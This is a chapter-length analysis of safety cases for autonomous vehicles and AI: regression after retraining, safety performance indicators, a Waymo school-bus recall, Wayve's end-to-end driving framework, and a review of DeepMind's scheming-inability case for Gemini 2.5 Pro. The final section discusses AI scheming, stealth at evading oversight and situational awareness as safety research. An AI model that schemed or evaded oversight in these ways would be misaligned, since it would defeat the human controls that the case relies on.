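The evidence discussed so far describes a vehicle at one moment, with one version of its software. After launch, developers retrain the detector, cities move their traffic lights and cameras drift out of adjustment. The last template that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl therefore sets out the argument that a vehicle will remain safe and effective after it enters service.

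### Three claims about change

The template divides this top claim into three subclaims: the agreed changes are adequate, the team implements and deploys them correctly, and the infrastructure for change is adequate.

The argument for the agreed changes largely repeats the one for the original requirements but adds an impact assessment. The team has to work out what else a change affects. For example, a new detector may need different guards. The team also has to consider the risk of leaving the system unchanged, because a known critical flaw may be more dangerous than an imperfect fix.

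The argument for implementation treats conventional and learned components separately. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that existing engineering processes are adequate for conventional software. For a learned component, they think the team will almost certainly need extra checks for unintended behaviour. During deployment, a fleet may run several versions at once, so the team also has to show that these versions interact safely. A phased roll-out lets the team try the change on a few vehicles first. Someone must then update the safety case and approve it.

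The infrastructure for change is the organisation's arrangements for noticing and handling changes. They have to cover an immediate response to an attack, a security update some weeks later, and new legislation after several years. They also have to cover changing road conditions, which can make a case wrong even if the software stays the same, so reviewers should compare incident reports with the hazard frequencies that the case assumed. The arrangements will also need to change, as will the arrangements for changing them, so the template limits how many of these levels it covers.

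### Why retraining affects behaviour nobody meant to change

Engineers can divide conventional software into parts and check that changing one part does not affect the others. They can rarely do this with a neural network, because it uses the same weights to detect people in coats and people in T-shirts. Retraining the invented shuttle's detector on winter images may therefore also change how it detects people in summer.

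An average can hide the damage:

new miss rate = old miss rate − share newly found + share newly missed

In the TIGARS experiment on network traffic, for example, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy but also introduced regression faults. Nearly half of its errors after retraining were new, if the accuracy and the regression faults were measured on the same items.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression testing to show that the new version performs at the same level as the old one. This requirement is too weak if "level" means an average. If the retrained shuttle detector found 30 more people in winter coats but missed 10 wheelchair users it used to find, it would pass with a higher average score than the old version.

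The team could instead run both versions on the same recorded encounters and count the pedestrians that only the old version detected. If it finds none in 3,000 independent encounters, it can be 95% confident that such new misses occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. But if the old version's own miss rate is known only to be below 1 in 1,000, the two results together support a limit no lower than 2 in 1,000 for the new version. With 30,000 encounters and still no new misses, the limit would be 1.1 in 1,000. Testing a detector on this many encounters is feasible because replaying recordings costs much less than driving. The method works less well for planning software, because a recording cannot show how a cyclist would have reacted if the shuttle had moved differently.

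After retraining, the shuttle team would have to re-establish several parts of its case:

- The requirements and the hazard analysis still fit the changed vehicle.
- The new training data are adequate, including their labels.
- The detector meets its limits in every listed condition, on the vehicle's own computer.
- The guards still work. The team measured their miss rates on the old detector's failures, and the new one may fail differently.
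- Past driving still counts. Bloomfield and Rushby accept predictions from failure-free operation only if the case deals with software updates and changes in the environment.

### The doubts about change

Bloomfield and colleagues again list defeaters with possible answers:

| Doubt | Claim it affects | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers may be unable to trace a change to requirements in a learned component | Agreed changes | Test more, including regression tests, and revise the requirements |
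| The change may be too complex to specify | Agreed changes | Analyse its impact, test more, and deploy in a limited way |
| The team may find no practicable controls for changes to a learned component | Agreed changes; implementation | Use limited deployment and a staged roll-out |
| Test cases for a modified learned component may be hard to define | Implementation | Use the impact analysis to choose tests, and add more |
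| Nobody may be able to certify or accept the updated system | Implementation | Write requirements that non-specialists can follow, and compare the risks of updating and not updating |
| Changes may be too frequent for the framework | Infrastructure | Monitor performance continually, and set permitted ranges for parameters |
| Sensors may drift and components wear out | Infrastructure | Use monitors, maintenance and tests in service |
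| Accident investigators may lack information | Infrastructure | Keep suitable logs and make decisions explainable |
| Good practice may be scarce | Infrastructure | Consult varied experts, justify departures from existing practice, and deploy in a limited way |
| Versions and components may become incompatible over the years | All | Identify obsolete parts early, and revise the requirements |
| Machine learning may amplify ordinary engineering problems | All | Use existing quality criteria, and consider expanding them |

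Retraining makes the doubts about tracing, test cases and controls particularly hard to answer, because nobody can list the behaviours it has altered. A staged roll-out reliably reveals only fairly common faults. If an update makes the shuttles miss an extra 1 pedestrian in 10,000, a first stage with 3,000 encounters has about a one-in-four chance of including such a miss. A roll-out in June also provides no evidence about how the shuttles perform in snow.

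In the template's worked example, several defeaters initially challenge the claim that the team has implemented the changes correctly. The team then splits this into separate claims about conventional and learned changes. The defeater about conventional changes no longer applies, so the team can hide it but keep it as a record. Where new evidence answers a defeater, the team can turn that defeater into an ordinary claim that supports confidence in the change. The defeater about re-verifying the learned component stays open, because Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the repeated tests may not be enough to rebut it. The team would then have to accept it as a residual doubt or hold back the update.

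The defeaters for the argument about the framework for changes are that unexpected changes may occur and that the framework may not accommodate some types of change. The proposed evidence includes the results of periodic reviews, minutes of safety meetings, experience with earlier changes and compliance with standards. This can show that people regularly look for changes, but it is weaker evidence that they find the important ones in time.

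### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a quantity measured in service and compared with a threshold to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the critical claim is that a car will not collide with pedestrians, and a lesser claim supporting it is that the car keeps a one-metre buffer between itself and them. The car can breach the buffer without hurting anyone, so breaches can give a warning before a collision happens.

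Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane give a stricter definition of safety performance indicators (SPIs) in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). They exclude any measure that has no threshold or no link to a claim in the safety case. Smooth cornering may matter to passengers, but it is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% miss rate is not an SPI until someone decides what rate the whole vehicle can tolerate.

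The same indicator can reveal different problems depending on how the operator groups the data. Suppose a fleet of 200 shuttles normally breaches the buffer 200 times a week, or about once per shuttle. If one shuttle has nine breaches in a week, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the fleet's total rises to 260 after an update, the average is still only 1.3 breaches per shuttle, a change nobody would notice in a single vehicle. But the fleet-wide increase is about four times the normal random variation, so the update or the safety case probably has a fault.

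Interpreting very rare events also requires the fleet's history. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet within that budget would have about a 10% probability of at least one incident in 10 million kilometres, so a single incident is unwelcome but could be chance. The probability of two or more would be about 0.5%.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that a developer must build SPIs into the safety case, collect data on violations and use it to improve the product. The SPIs must include leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, and not only lagging ones, such as collisions. The standard also requires the developer to record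 which version of the system produced the data, and to consider changing the SPIs when assessing an update.

An SPI is better at revealing a false claim than at confirming a true one. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can fail without any SPI violation, and that a large case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. If the car measures the buffer with its own perception, a pedestrian whom the detector misses produces no recorded breach, so an update that made the detector worse could reduce recorded breaches. The operator would need an independent check, such as people reviewing a sample of recordings.

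Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to monitor other SPIs. One counts losses that no lower-level SPI warned about, so it would reveal a poor set of SPIs only after a loss.

### A robotaxi recall

A 2025 recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how an update can disturb behaviour that nobody meant to change. It serves only as an illustration for Assurance 2.0, because the official record describes no assurance case and does not specify whether the update involved retraining.

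Waymo's cars had features to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo reported that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then concluded that they were in its way, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. According to the report, the features had not caused this problem before the release.

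Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. That month, NHTSA opened an investigation in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

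In an assurance case, the critical claim might be that the car does not injure children getting on or off a bus. A lesser claim would be that the car stays stopped until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its arm, and the safety performance indicator (SPI) would be the rate of illegal passes. Anyone assessing the impact of the August release would have had to check which other features used the predictions. Testing prediction accuracy could not have shown this, because the predictions could improve and still trigger an old feature in new situations.

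The problem recurred after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. The August release had caused one kind of failure, but correcting the software alone could not restore the lesser claim, because that claim also depended on the remote assistants.

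In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report.

### Can a case be indefeasible if service data may overturn part of it?

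An indefeasible case is supposed to leave no credible doubt that would change the decision, but a team that collects SPIs expects that service data may show some of its claims to be false. Bloomfield and Rushby see no conflict, because indefeasibility applies to the critical overall claims while SPIs track lesser ones. If a problem with a lesser claim spreads to a critical one, they attribute it to a deficiency in the case rather than a flaw in the indefeasibility standard.

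This answer works when the critical claim has enough support without the false subclaim. Waymo reported that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, so a false claim about staying stopped did not by itself mean that a car would hit a child. But in Assurance 2.0, subclaims should entail their parent claim. If the argument depends on the car staying stopped every time, a single illegal pass removes the support for the critical claim, even though that claim may still be true.

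A team can reduce this problem by building a tolerance into the lesser claim. It might claim that the car breaches the one-metre buffer on fewer than 1 in 1,000 occasions, and show that the risk of collision is acceptable even at that rate. Isolated breaches then don't invalidate the argument, but a breach rate above the threshold does, unless something else, such as an emergency brake, independently supports the critical claim.

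Before launch, the team also has to decide which claims are critical. Many people would include staying stopped for a school bus, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If the team could decide afterwards, it could classify any claim that failed as not critical.

Bloomfield and Rushby are right that a deficient case does not discredit the indefeasibility standard, just as a faulty proof does not discredit mathematics. But assessors still cannot tell at launch whether a case is indefeasible or only appears to be. Rushby concedes that an indefeasible case may turn out to be wrong. This allows for surprises, but it helps less with a learned component, whose need for later changes is foreseeable.

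Narrowing the decision is more defensible. The claim could be that a small fleet is safe enough for the next three months, provided that the operator monitors it and restricts or withdraws it before the risk becomes unacceptable. If data then led to a restriction, that would be part of the plan and would not show that the original approval was unjustified. This fits the period-by-period approval that Bloomfield and Rushby favour, though they do not give it as their answer to the conflict.

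It also makes claims about monitoring and response critical, so they need indefeasible support of their own. Ratiu and colleagues list doubts about them: a warning may come too late, engineers may not find the cause in time, and restricting the vehicles may not prevent a loss. In Waymo's case, the citations continued until 14 November, more than seven weeks after field monitoring detected the first event.

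## Wayve's end-to-end driving system

The arguments described so far make separate claims about parts of a vehicle, such as its detector, guards and brakes. Wayve, a London company, builds a driving system called AV2.0 that has far fewer such parts, because a single neural network turns sensor readings into driving decisions. *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, a July 2026 Reuters report by Shirouzu, contrasts this "end-to-end" design with the traditional one, which combines AI with hand-written code and detailed maps.

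Chen and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0 in 2025. The team consisted of six researchers at the University of Warwick and Eric Barbier, a functional safety expert at Wayve. They published three fragments of the safety case and a framework for organising it.

### Why one network is hard to split into claims

A conventional self-driving system works in steps. Perception builds a local model, planning chooses a path through it, and control steers and brakes along that path. A team can give each step its own share of the tolerable failures:

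P(dangerous failure) ≤ P(perception fails) + P(planning fails, given a correct local model) + P(control fails, given a safe path)

Suppose the invented shuttle's developers can tolerate 10 dangerous failures in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. They might allow 6 for perception, 3 for planning and 1 for control. They could then test perception on labelled recordings, planning in simulation and the brakes on a test bench. If each part stays within its allowance, the total stays within 10 even if the failures are related.

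An end-to-end network replaces all three steps with one function:

path = *f*(sensor data)

The team can still count how often the whole system fails, but it cannot break that count down by cause. If the shuttle passes too close to a pedestrian, no intermediate result shows whether the network overlooked her or misjudged her speed. The team also has no list of detected objects to compare with human labels, so it cannot measure recall.

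Guards also become harder to build. A pure end-to-end network provides no local model for an action guard to use, so the guard would need separate perception. A conventional backup would still work because it has its own sensing.

Waymo's design gives a guard more to check than Wayve's does. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the company trains its model end to end, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which Waymo uses to check safety while the car is driving. Those objects come from learned perception, so perception errors may also affect the checks.

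Dividing a system into steps creates its own risks, because the team must show that the steps work together. In the Tempe crash, the Uber system detected the woman in time but discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. An end-to-end network has no hand-designed interfaces where information can be lost this way. Testing the whole network also measures how the car drives, which matters more for a pedestrian's safety than recall.

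Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, recognises that the design needs a different kind of argument. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says Wayve cannot simply add data and hope the network's errors disappear. He wants a system that stays end-to-end but is functionally safe and supports "a robust behavioral safety case".

### A division by process

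Chen and colleagues divide the safety case by how people develop and operate the car. As in the Dstl templates, they first go from safety to requirements, then divide the argument at three levels.

The first level has three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. The second level divides each phase into stages taken from international standards:

| Phase | Stages | Main standards |
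|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Elicitation, analysis, specification, checking, management | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 and ISO/IEC 24766, on requirements engineering |
| Verification and validation | Analysis of test requirements, test planning, test case design, setting up the test environment, test execution, closure | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, on software testing, and ISO 26262 |
| After deployment | Monitoring, incident handling, change management, updates and maintenance | ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving |

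ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It does not cover harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera that performs poorly in glare. ISO 21448 covers those cases, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Chen and colleagues discuss both, but neither document provides any of the stages in the table.

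That choice leaves a gap in the framework. Chen and colleagues place component development in the requirements phase, but none of that phase's five stages is about training a network. A reviewer who wanted to question how Wayve trained AV2.0 would have no obvious place to start. ISO/PAS 8800, whose lifecycle for AI systems includes checking training data and AI-specific hazards, could have supplied the missing stages.

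The third level uses six factors from manufacturing quality control, where engineers use them to look for the cause of a defect. Chen and colleagues adapt them to describe any process as people using machines and methods, within an organisation, to turn input materials into output materials.

- Materials are the documents, data sets and test results that go into a stage or come out of it.
- Methods are the techniques for producing those materials.
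- Machines are the tools and technologies that support the work.
- People are the staff responsible for producing the materials.
- Environment means the organisation's policies and working conditions.
- Measurement means evaluating the other five.

Measurement is therefore different from the rest. Each of the other five factors has an argument of its own and a second argument that measures its evidence, which makes ten subcases per stage:

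15 stages × (5 factors + 5 measurements) = 150 subcases

Chen and colleagues call this a minimum, because recorded doubts would add to it. Two doubts per subcase would mean 300 to investigate. The researchers put the material into 15 spreadsheets, one for each of the five factors in each of the three phases, and want software to draw the diagrams from these spreadsheets later.

### The three published fragments

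Three of the 15 spreadsheets appear in the paper, with entries for AV2.0. They cover 30 of the 150 subcases. One line from each shows the pattern:

| Fragment | Claim | Evidence | Measurement claim | Evidence for the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements: materials | The artefacts for eliciting requirements are appropriate | Documented requirements for the operational design domain | These requirements are complete and correct | Review report |
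| Verification: people | The staff responsible for test planning are appropriate | The test manager's résumé | The test manager is suitably qualified and experienced | Report on a competence check |
| After deployment: methods | The techniques for monitoring the vehicle are appropriate | Documented techniques for continuous monitoring and logging | These techniques have passed an audit | Audit report based on ISO/TS 5083 and ISO 21434 |

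**Requirements and data.** The first evidence is a set of documents describing where the car should drive, how it should behave and what customers want. The team then refines and ranks these requirements, and reviewers check the results against published quality criteria, such as whether each requirement expresses a single need and is consistent with the others. A requirements traceability matrix, change logs and a version history complete the evidence.

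Chen and colleagues describe the data set as the key artefact for an end-to-end system, but the spreadsheet has no separate line for it. The data set appears only through a data-quality score from a method called OASISS, which they list as evidence that the ranked requirements are good. Someone who doubted the data would have no claim about the data to attach a defeater to.

The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes the three steps of OASISS, which Warwick and Wayve developed together. Assessors first check whether the data cover the conditions the car may meet, including some outside its intended domain. If a car is not designed for snow but will drive in London, the data should still include snow, because it occasionally snows there. Assessors then compare how often conditions occur in the data with how often they occur where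 the car will be deployed. Finally, developers may justify not meeting a requirement.

That last step is the closest thing in the framework to a residual doubt, because developers must identify a shortcoming and explain why the car is safe despite it. The university also says OASISS "will determine whether a self-driving system or product is safe enough", but a check on data can't establish that. Suppose it snows 1% of the time in a city, and 100 of 10,000 hours of footage show snow. The proportion is right, but those 100 hours may not include a child running out from behind a van. If the network learns by imitating drivers, the footage must also show them responding well. Adding a lot of footage of people driving too fast in snow would make the car more dangerous, even though the data would be more representative.

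The second fragment lists the people needed at each stage of testing. Its 17 entries cover nine roles, and the test manager's résumé appears four times. Assessors use interviews or workshops to compare each résumé with the criteria for a suitably qualified and experienced person. The criteria for a test manager include a relevant degree, experience of validating machine-learning models, and an understanding of end-to-end systems.

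These checks could prevent mistakes, such as giving a simulator to someone who does not know its limits. But competent people can still run too few tests or choose the wrong ones. The fragment also involves developers in designing and running the tests, and it contains no claim about the testers' independence. AMLAS, by contrast, requires people outside the development team to control the final test data.

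In the line for test execution, the claim is about the staff who set up the test environment, apparently because someone copied it from the line above. The error is small and easy to correct, but it shows that a case can have every required entry and still contain the wrong claim.

The third fragment lists 15 groups of techniques for use after deployment. Monitoring includes logging data from the car, combining data across the fleet, tracking performance over time and assessing security threats. After an incident, engineers would use established methods to find the causes, then correct them. Before a change, they would assess its impact, test again and update the safety case. Updates have their own release process and security checks.

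For all 15 groups, the measurement claim is that the documented techniques have passed an audit. The evidence is an audit report based on ISO/TS 5083 and the vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO 21434. The fragment does not specify what performance to track or what result should lead Wayve to restrict the cars. It therefore contains no safety performance indicators as Koopman and Kane define them.

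Chen and colleagues also list functional decomposition as a way to assess a change's impact. This may work for the vehicle as a whole, since engineers can consider braking and steering separately, but it helps little with retraining, which can change any of the network's behaviour.

### From good process to safe driving

The three fragments contain 41 pieces of evidence, none of which is a result from driving the car or simulating it. This is partly because Chen and colleagues count test results as materials and did not publish the materials spreadsheet for verification, where those results would belong. They chose requirements because these determine what the system learns, test staff because testing depends on them, and later monitoring because AI models are sensitive to changes in their data. These reasons are sensible, but the choice leaves out the part of the case that would show how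 safely AV2.0 drives.

Process evidence does have a place in a safety case, as Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight showed. For the shuttle, suppose the team replaced its detector and planner with one network and claimed:

*When a pedestrian steps into the shuttle's path at least 20 metres ahead, the shuttle stops before reaching her in all but 1 in 10,000 cases.*

If the network passed 30,000 independent simulated encounters without a failure, the team would have 95% confidence that its failure rate in the simulation was below about 1 in 10,000 encounters. Process evidence could not replace those encounters, but it could help resolve doubts about the result. A version history could show that the tested network was the one in the shuttle, and competence checks could make it less likely that the testers had misconfigured the simulator. The team would still have to compare the simulation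 with a test track to show that the simulated encounters resembled real ones.

Following a good process could be stronger evidence of safety if end-to-end driving, like aircraft software, had a record connecting good process with safe systems. Chen and colleagues note that standards alone can hardly justify an end-to-end system, because the technology lacks validated standards. Yet they take the stages of their framework from standards and check much of the evidence through audits against standards. A weakness in ISO/TS 5083 could therefore affect both the list of stages after deployment and the audits of those stages.

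### The missing defeaters

Chen and colleagues want to make defeaters easier to handle, and they list residual doubts and confirmation bias among the unsolved problems in Assurance 2.0. But their spreadsheets have columns only for claims, evidence and measurement, and the published fragments contain no specific defeaters or answers to them.

Measurement partly serves the same purpose as defeaters, since it involves checking whether each piece of evidence is good enough. But most measurement claims state that a document or person has passed a check, while a defeater gives a particular reason why the check might be misleading. For instance, a reviewer might object that the monitoring techniques passed their audit but rely on the driving network to notice near misses. The network would then fail to report the pedestrians it had overlooked, and a second audit would not fix that problem.

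Chen and colleagues also depart from the method's usual practice by using side claims for measurement, not to justify a step in the argument. For test planning, they use the side claim to check the evidence about people, machines, methods, materials and environment, but the case also needs a reason why the test plan is appropriate when all five factors are satisfactory. Suitable staff with good tools can still write a plan that omits junctions. The argument provides the missing reason only if measuring the materials includes checking what the plan covers.

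The fragments outline evidence for a safety case, but the search for doubts that indefeasible confidence requires has not begun.

### Is the case complete?

Chen and colleagues say that their three levels ensure "exhaustive coverage of safety arguments". They criticise the Dstl templates for lacking a general scheme to guide developers to every argument they need. The framework's advantage here is that an empty cell is easy to notice, whereas readers of a free-form argument may not notice that it omits the test tools.

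But the cells cover activities, and a vehicle can be dangerous because of a hazard that nobody considered during any of them. Unlike the Dstl templates, the published materials for AV2.0's requirements include no hazard analysis. Hazard analysis is named only for the post-deployment stage, as a way to assess changes.

The list of 150 cells is also not fixed. Chen and colleagues describe the standards as examples and expect other fields to choose different ones, which would change the number of stages. In their requirements fragment, they mark two of the five stages "N/A" because other stages already contain the same documents. That is reasonable, but it means the stages overlap, although the framework is supposed to keep claims mutually exclusive.

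The framework also does not depend on the car having an end-to-end network. Chen and colleagues present this generality as a strength and suggest that an aircraft maker could use the same approach with aviation standards. A company could also apply it to a car with separate perception and planning. The framework therefore mostly avoids the problem of dividing claims about a single network rather than solving it. A team could instead divide the claims by driving situation, with separate claims about junctions, parked vehicles and cyclists. It could test these claims about behaviour without looking inside the network, but it would still have to show that the list of situations was adequate.

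In answer to their three research questions, Chen and colleagues say that the levels make a case complete, the spreadsheets make it quicker to write and the regular structure makes it easier to follow. They report no trial comparing the framework with another method on any of these points. They accept that their measurements are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence. OASISS adds numbers for data sets, but they leave numerical measures of confidence in other evidence to future work.

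### What Wayve's other safety work adds

Wayve and the University of Warwick did the work on OASISS within DriveSafeAI, a £1.9 million research project. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Building confidence in AI-based AV ecosystem* (2024), the project's four areas are generating test scenarios, system architecture, evaluating models and validating simulations. Wayve leads the project, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *DriveSafeAI*, so the results are not an outside assessment of the company's technology. Warwick says an independent advisory committee will comment on the approach.

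Wayve's simulation work is the most relevant to a behavioural case. *GAIA-2* (2025) presents a model that generates video from several cameras at once. Engineers can specify the car's motion, other road users, the weather and the road layout, so they can create rare situations without endangering anyone. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. James (2025) reports in *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International* that Wayve built it to evaluate end-to-end driving systems and that it has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2. According to EVMagz, Wayve trained it on about ten times as much data as GAIA-2.

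Such a simulator could supply the shuttle's 30,000 encounters, but unlike an ordinary simulator, it may have the same gaps as the driving network if both learn from similar footage. If that footage contains few wheelchair users in snow, the simulator may draw them badly or not at all, and the network would pass a test that omits its weakness. GAIA-2 can also build scenes from a driving model's internal representation, so anything the driving model fails to represent might be missing from the test. Wayve and Warwick have a further project, DriveSafeSim, to find out whether models like GAIA-3 are suitable for formal safety evaluation.

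In a 2026 funding announcement published by Zenzic, a British organisation for self-driving transport, Wayve also refers to its "safety-by-design architecture". An assurance case would have to state what that architecture prevents, for example by claiming that a separate brake stops the car regardless of the network's output.

AV2.0 already carries paying passengers. On 3 September 2026, Wayve and Uber launched rides anywhere in London except the airports, with a trained driver in every car (Wayve, 2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible. Britain has allowed driverless trials under a separate permit since May, but no operator in London had completed the first stage of the application by early September.

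The immediate decision is therefore whether the car is safe with an attentive driver, so the safety case needs a claim that the driver will notice a problem and react in time. That claim doesn't fit easily into the framework, which defines people as those who produce the materials at each stage. The fatal crash in Tempe showed that such a claim can be wrong. The London rides will produce records of when drivers intervene, and Wayve could replay those moments in simulation to estimate what the network would have done alone. Before removing the driver, Wayve would need evidence that the network or a backup can handle those situations.

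## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It did not use Assurance 2.0, but in April 2026 Stephen Barrett and colleagues, including Robin Bloomfield, applied the method to it in an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google had released a successor, Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier, so the review came too late to affect the original decision to use the model.

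DeepMind's case is what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an "inability" argument, which claims that an AI system lacks the ability to cause harm. A company could similarly argue that a shuttle is safe, however badly its detector works, because it cannot exceed walking pace. With this kind of argument, DeepMind does not have to show that the model's aims are good, which is much harder.

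### The argument and the tests

The case has two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. In the second branch, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities:

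severe harm requires stealth AND awareness

the model has NOT stealth OR NOT awareness

therefore the model cannot cause severe harm

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supports the first with published research and its own analysis of how a model might sabotage code, research or people's decisions. It supports the second by testing the model on tasks that require stealth or awareness. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven awareness challenges.

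The model therefore had some success at both stealth and awareness, and the second premise depends on where DeepMind sets the threshold for each. It compared the model with human testers for stealth and set a pass rate for awareness. Phuong and colleagues called the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take the human results "with a pinch of salt".

### How the reviewers worked

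Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. They had experience in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, but some had never worked on a safety case before. Their contact with DeepMind was limited. DeepMind explained what it meant by the top claim before the project began, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

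After some background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then examined the case's scope and structure, built a model of the system the case seemed to cover, and considered how such a system could cause severe harm. Two reviewers checked the logic of every step, taking one branch each, and then criticised each other's work. Others weighed the evidence and looked for counterexamples. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The reviewers set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy because developers tend to look for evidence that it is safe.

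It is hard to tell how much Assurance 2.0 added, because Barrett and colleagues did not compare it with another way of reviewing. They report that many of their main concerns were already evident from their first, unstructured reading, at least once they had pooled their notes. When they returned to those notes at the end, they found four significant points that the structured work had not developed, including that the safety case considers whether a model is able to scheme but not whether it tends to. The clearest benefit of the method is that it tied each doubt to a particular claim.

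The reviewers also spent much of their effort reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

### A top claim with missing terms

DeepMind's top claim is that a model "could not cause severe harm" in a particular deployment, even if its aims were misaligned. The claim uses the placeholders X and Y instead of specifying the model and deployment, and it is otherwise broader than the argument supporting it. Phuong and colleagues write mostly about severe harm through scheming, and their abstract calls the models "almost certainly incapable" of it, which is weaker than "could not". The reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, understood the broad wording to be intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.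 But the published argument covers only scheming, so the reviewers recommend either narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other ways a model could cause harm.

DeepMind also did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere, it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a more definite standard, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based this on a New York law on AI safety and a British government scale for security risks. DeepMind has a point that a company should not decide how much harm society will tolerate, but it could still state which level of harm its argument covers and let others judge whether that is enough.

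The next gap is between what DeepMind tested and the system that staff would use. In use, a language model comes with instructions, memory, software tools, access permissions, monitors and people who approve its work. The reviewers divide such a system into 11 components and say that DeepMind tested only one, the language model itself. This is a slight exaggeration, since by their own account many of the tests ran the model as an agent that could work with files on a computer. But the tests still differed from real use. Most of the awareness tests lasted a single session, for example, whereas a deployed assistant with a memory could gradually learn about its surroundings.

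It is also unclear where the model would be used. DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment", which could mean its own laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in the same month as the review, partly clarifies this. It defines internal deployment as release to Google employees and distinguishes high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. It still gives no figure for severe harm.

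Finally, DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this period to anything measurable. A vehicle's safety case may go out of date because the streets change, but here DeepMind itself is working to improve some of the abilities that the model lacks according to the safety case. It does so because planning and understanding people make a model more useful as well as stealthier. The reviewers therefore want DeepMind to state in advance what observations would invalidate the case.

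A narrower claim, invented here as an illustration, might read:

*Until 1 September, this version of the model, when DeepMind's researchers use it with the listed tools and a person approves every code change, cannot covertly cause a single incident with losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths.*

This claim includes a harm threshold, a system, a setting and an end date. It does not cover accidents or deliberate misuse by people, which would need separate arguments.

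### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the stealth premise?

The most important defeater concerns the first branch. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the claim that severe harm requires both abilities is a theory, although DeepMind did not present it as one. The stealth half rests on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The reasoning is that if ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people, a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill.

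DeepMind labels its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no examples and no formal threat modelling, only a short paragraph saying that oversight has historically kept all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. They offer two counterexamples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
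- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. It sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

At both Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, people with access to a powerful system made a mistake that the ordinary controls failed to stop. The harm did not require anyone to hide anything. However, Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike meets their definition.

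Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about a model that causes harm on purpose. CrowdStrike's engineers were not trying to get a destructive update past their colleagues, so the outage does not directly show how hard that would be. DeepMind could reasonably reply that it always meant its premise to be about sabotage.

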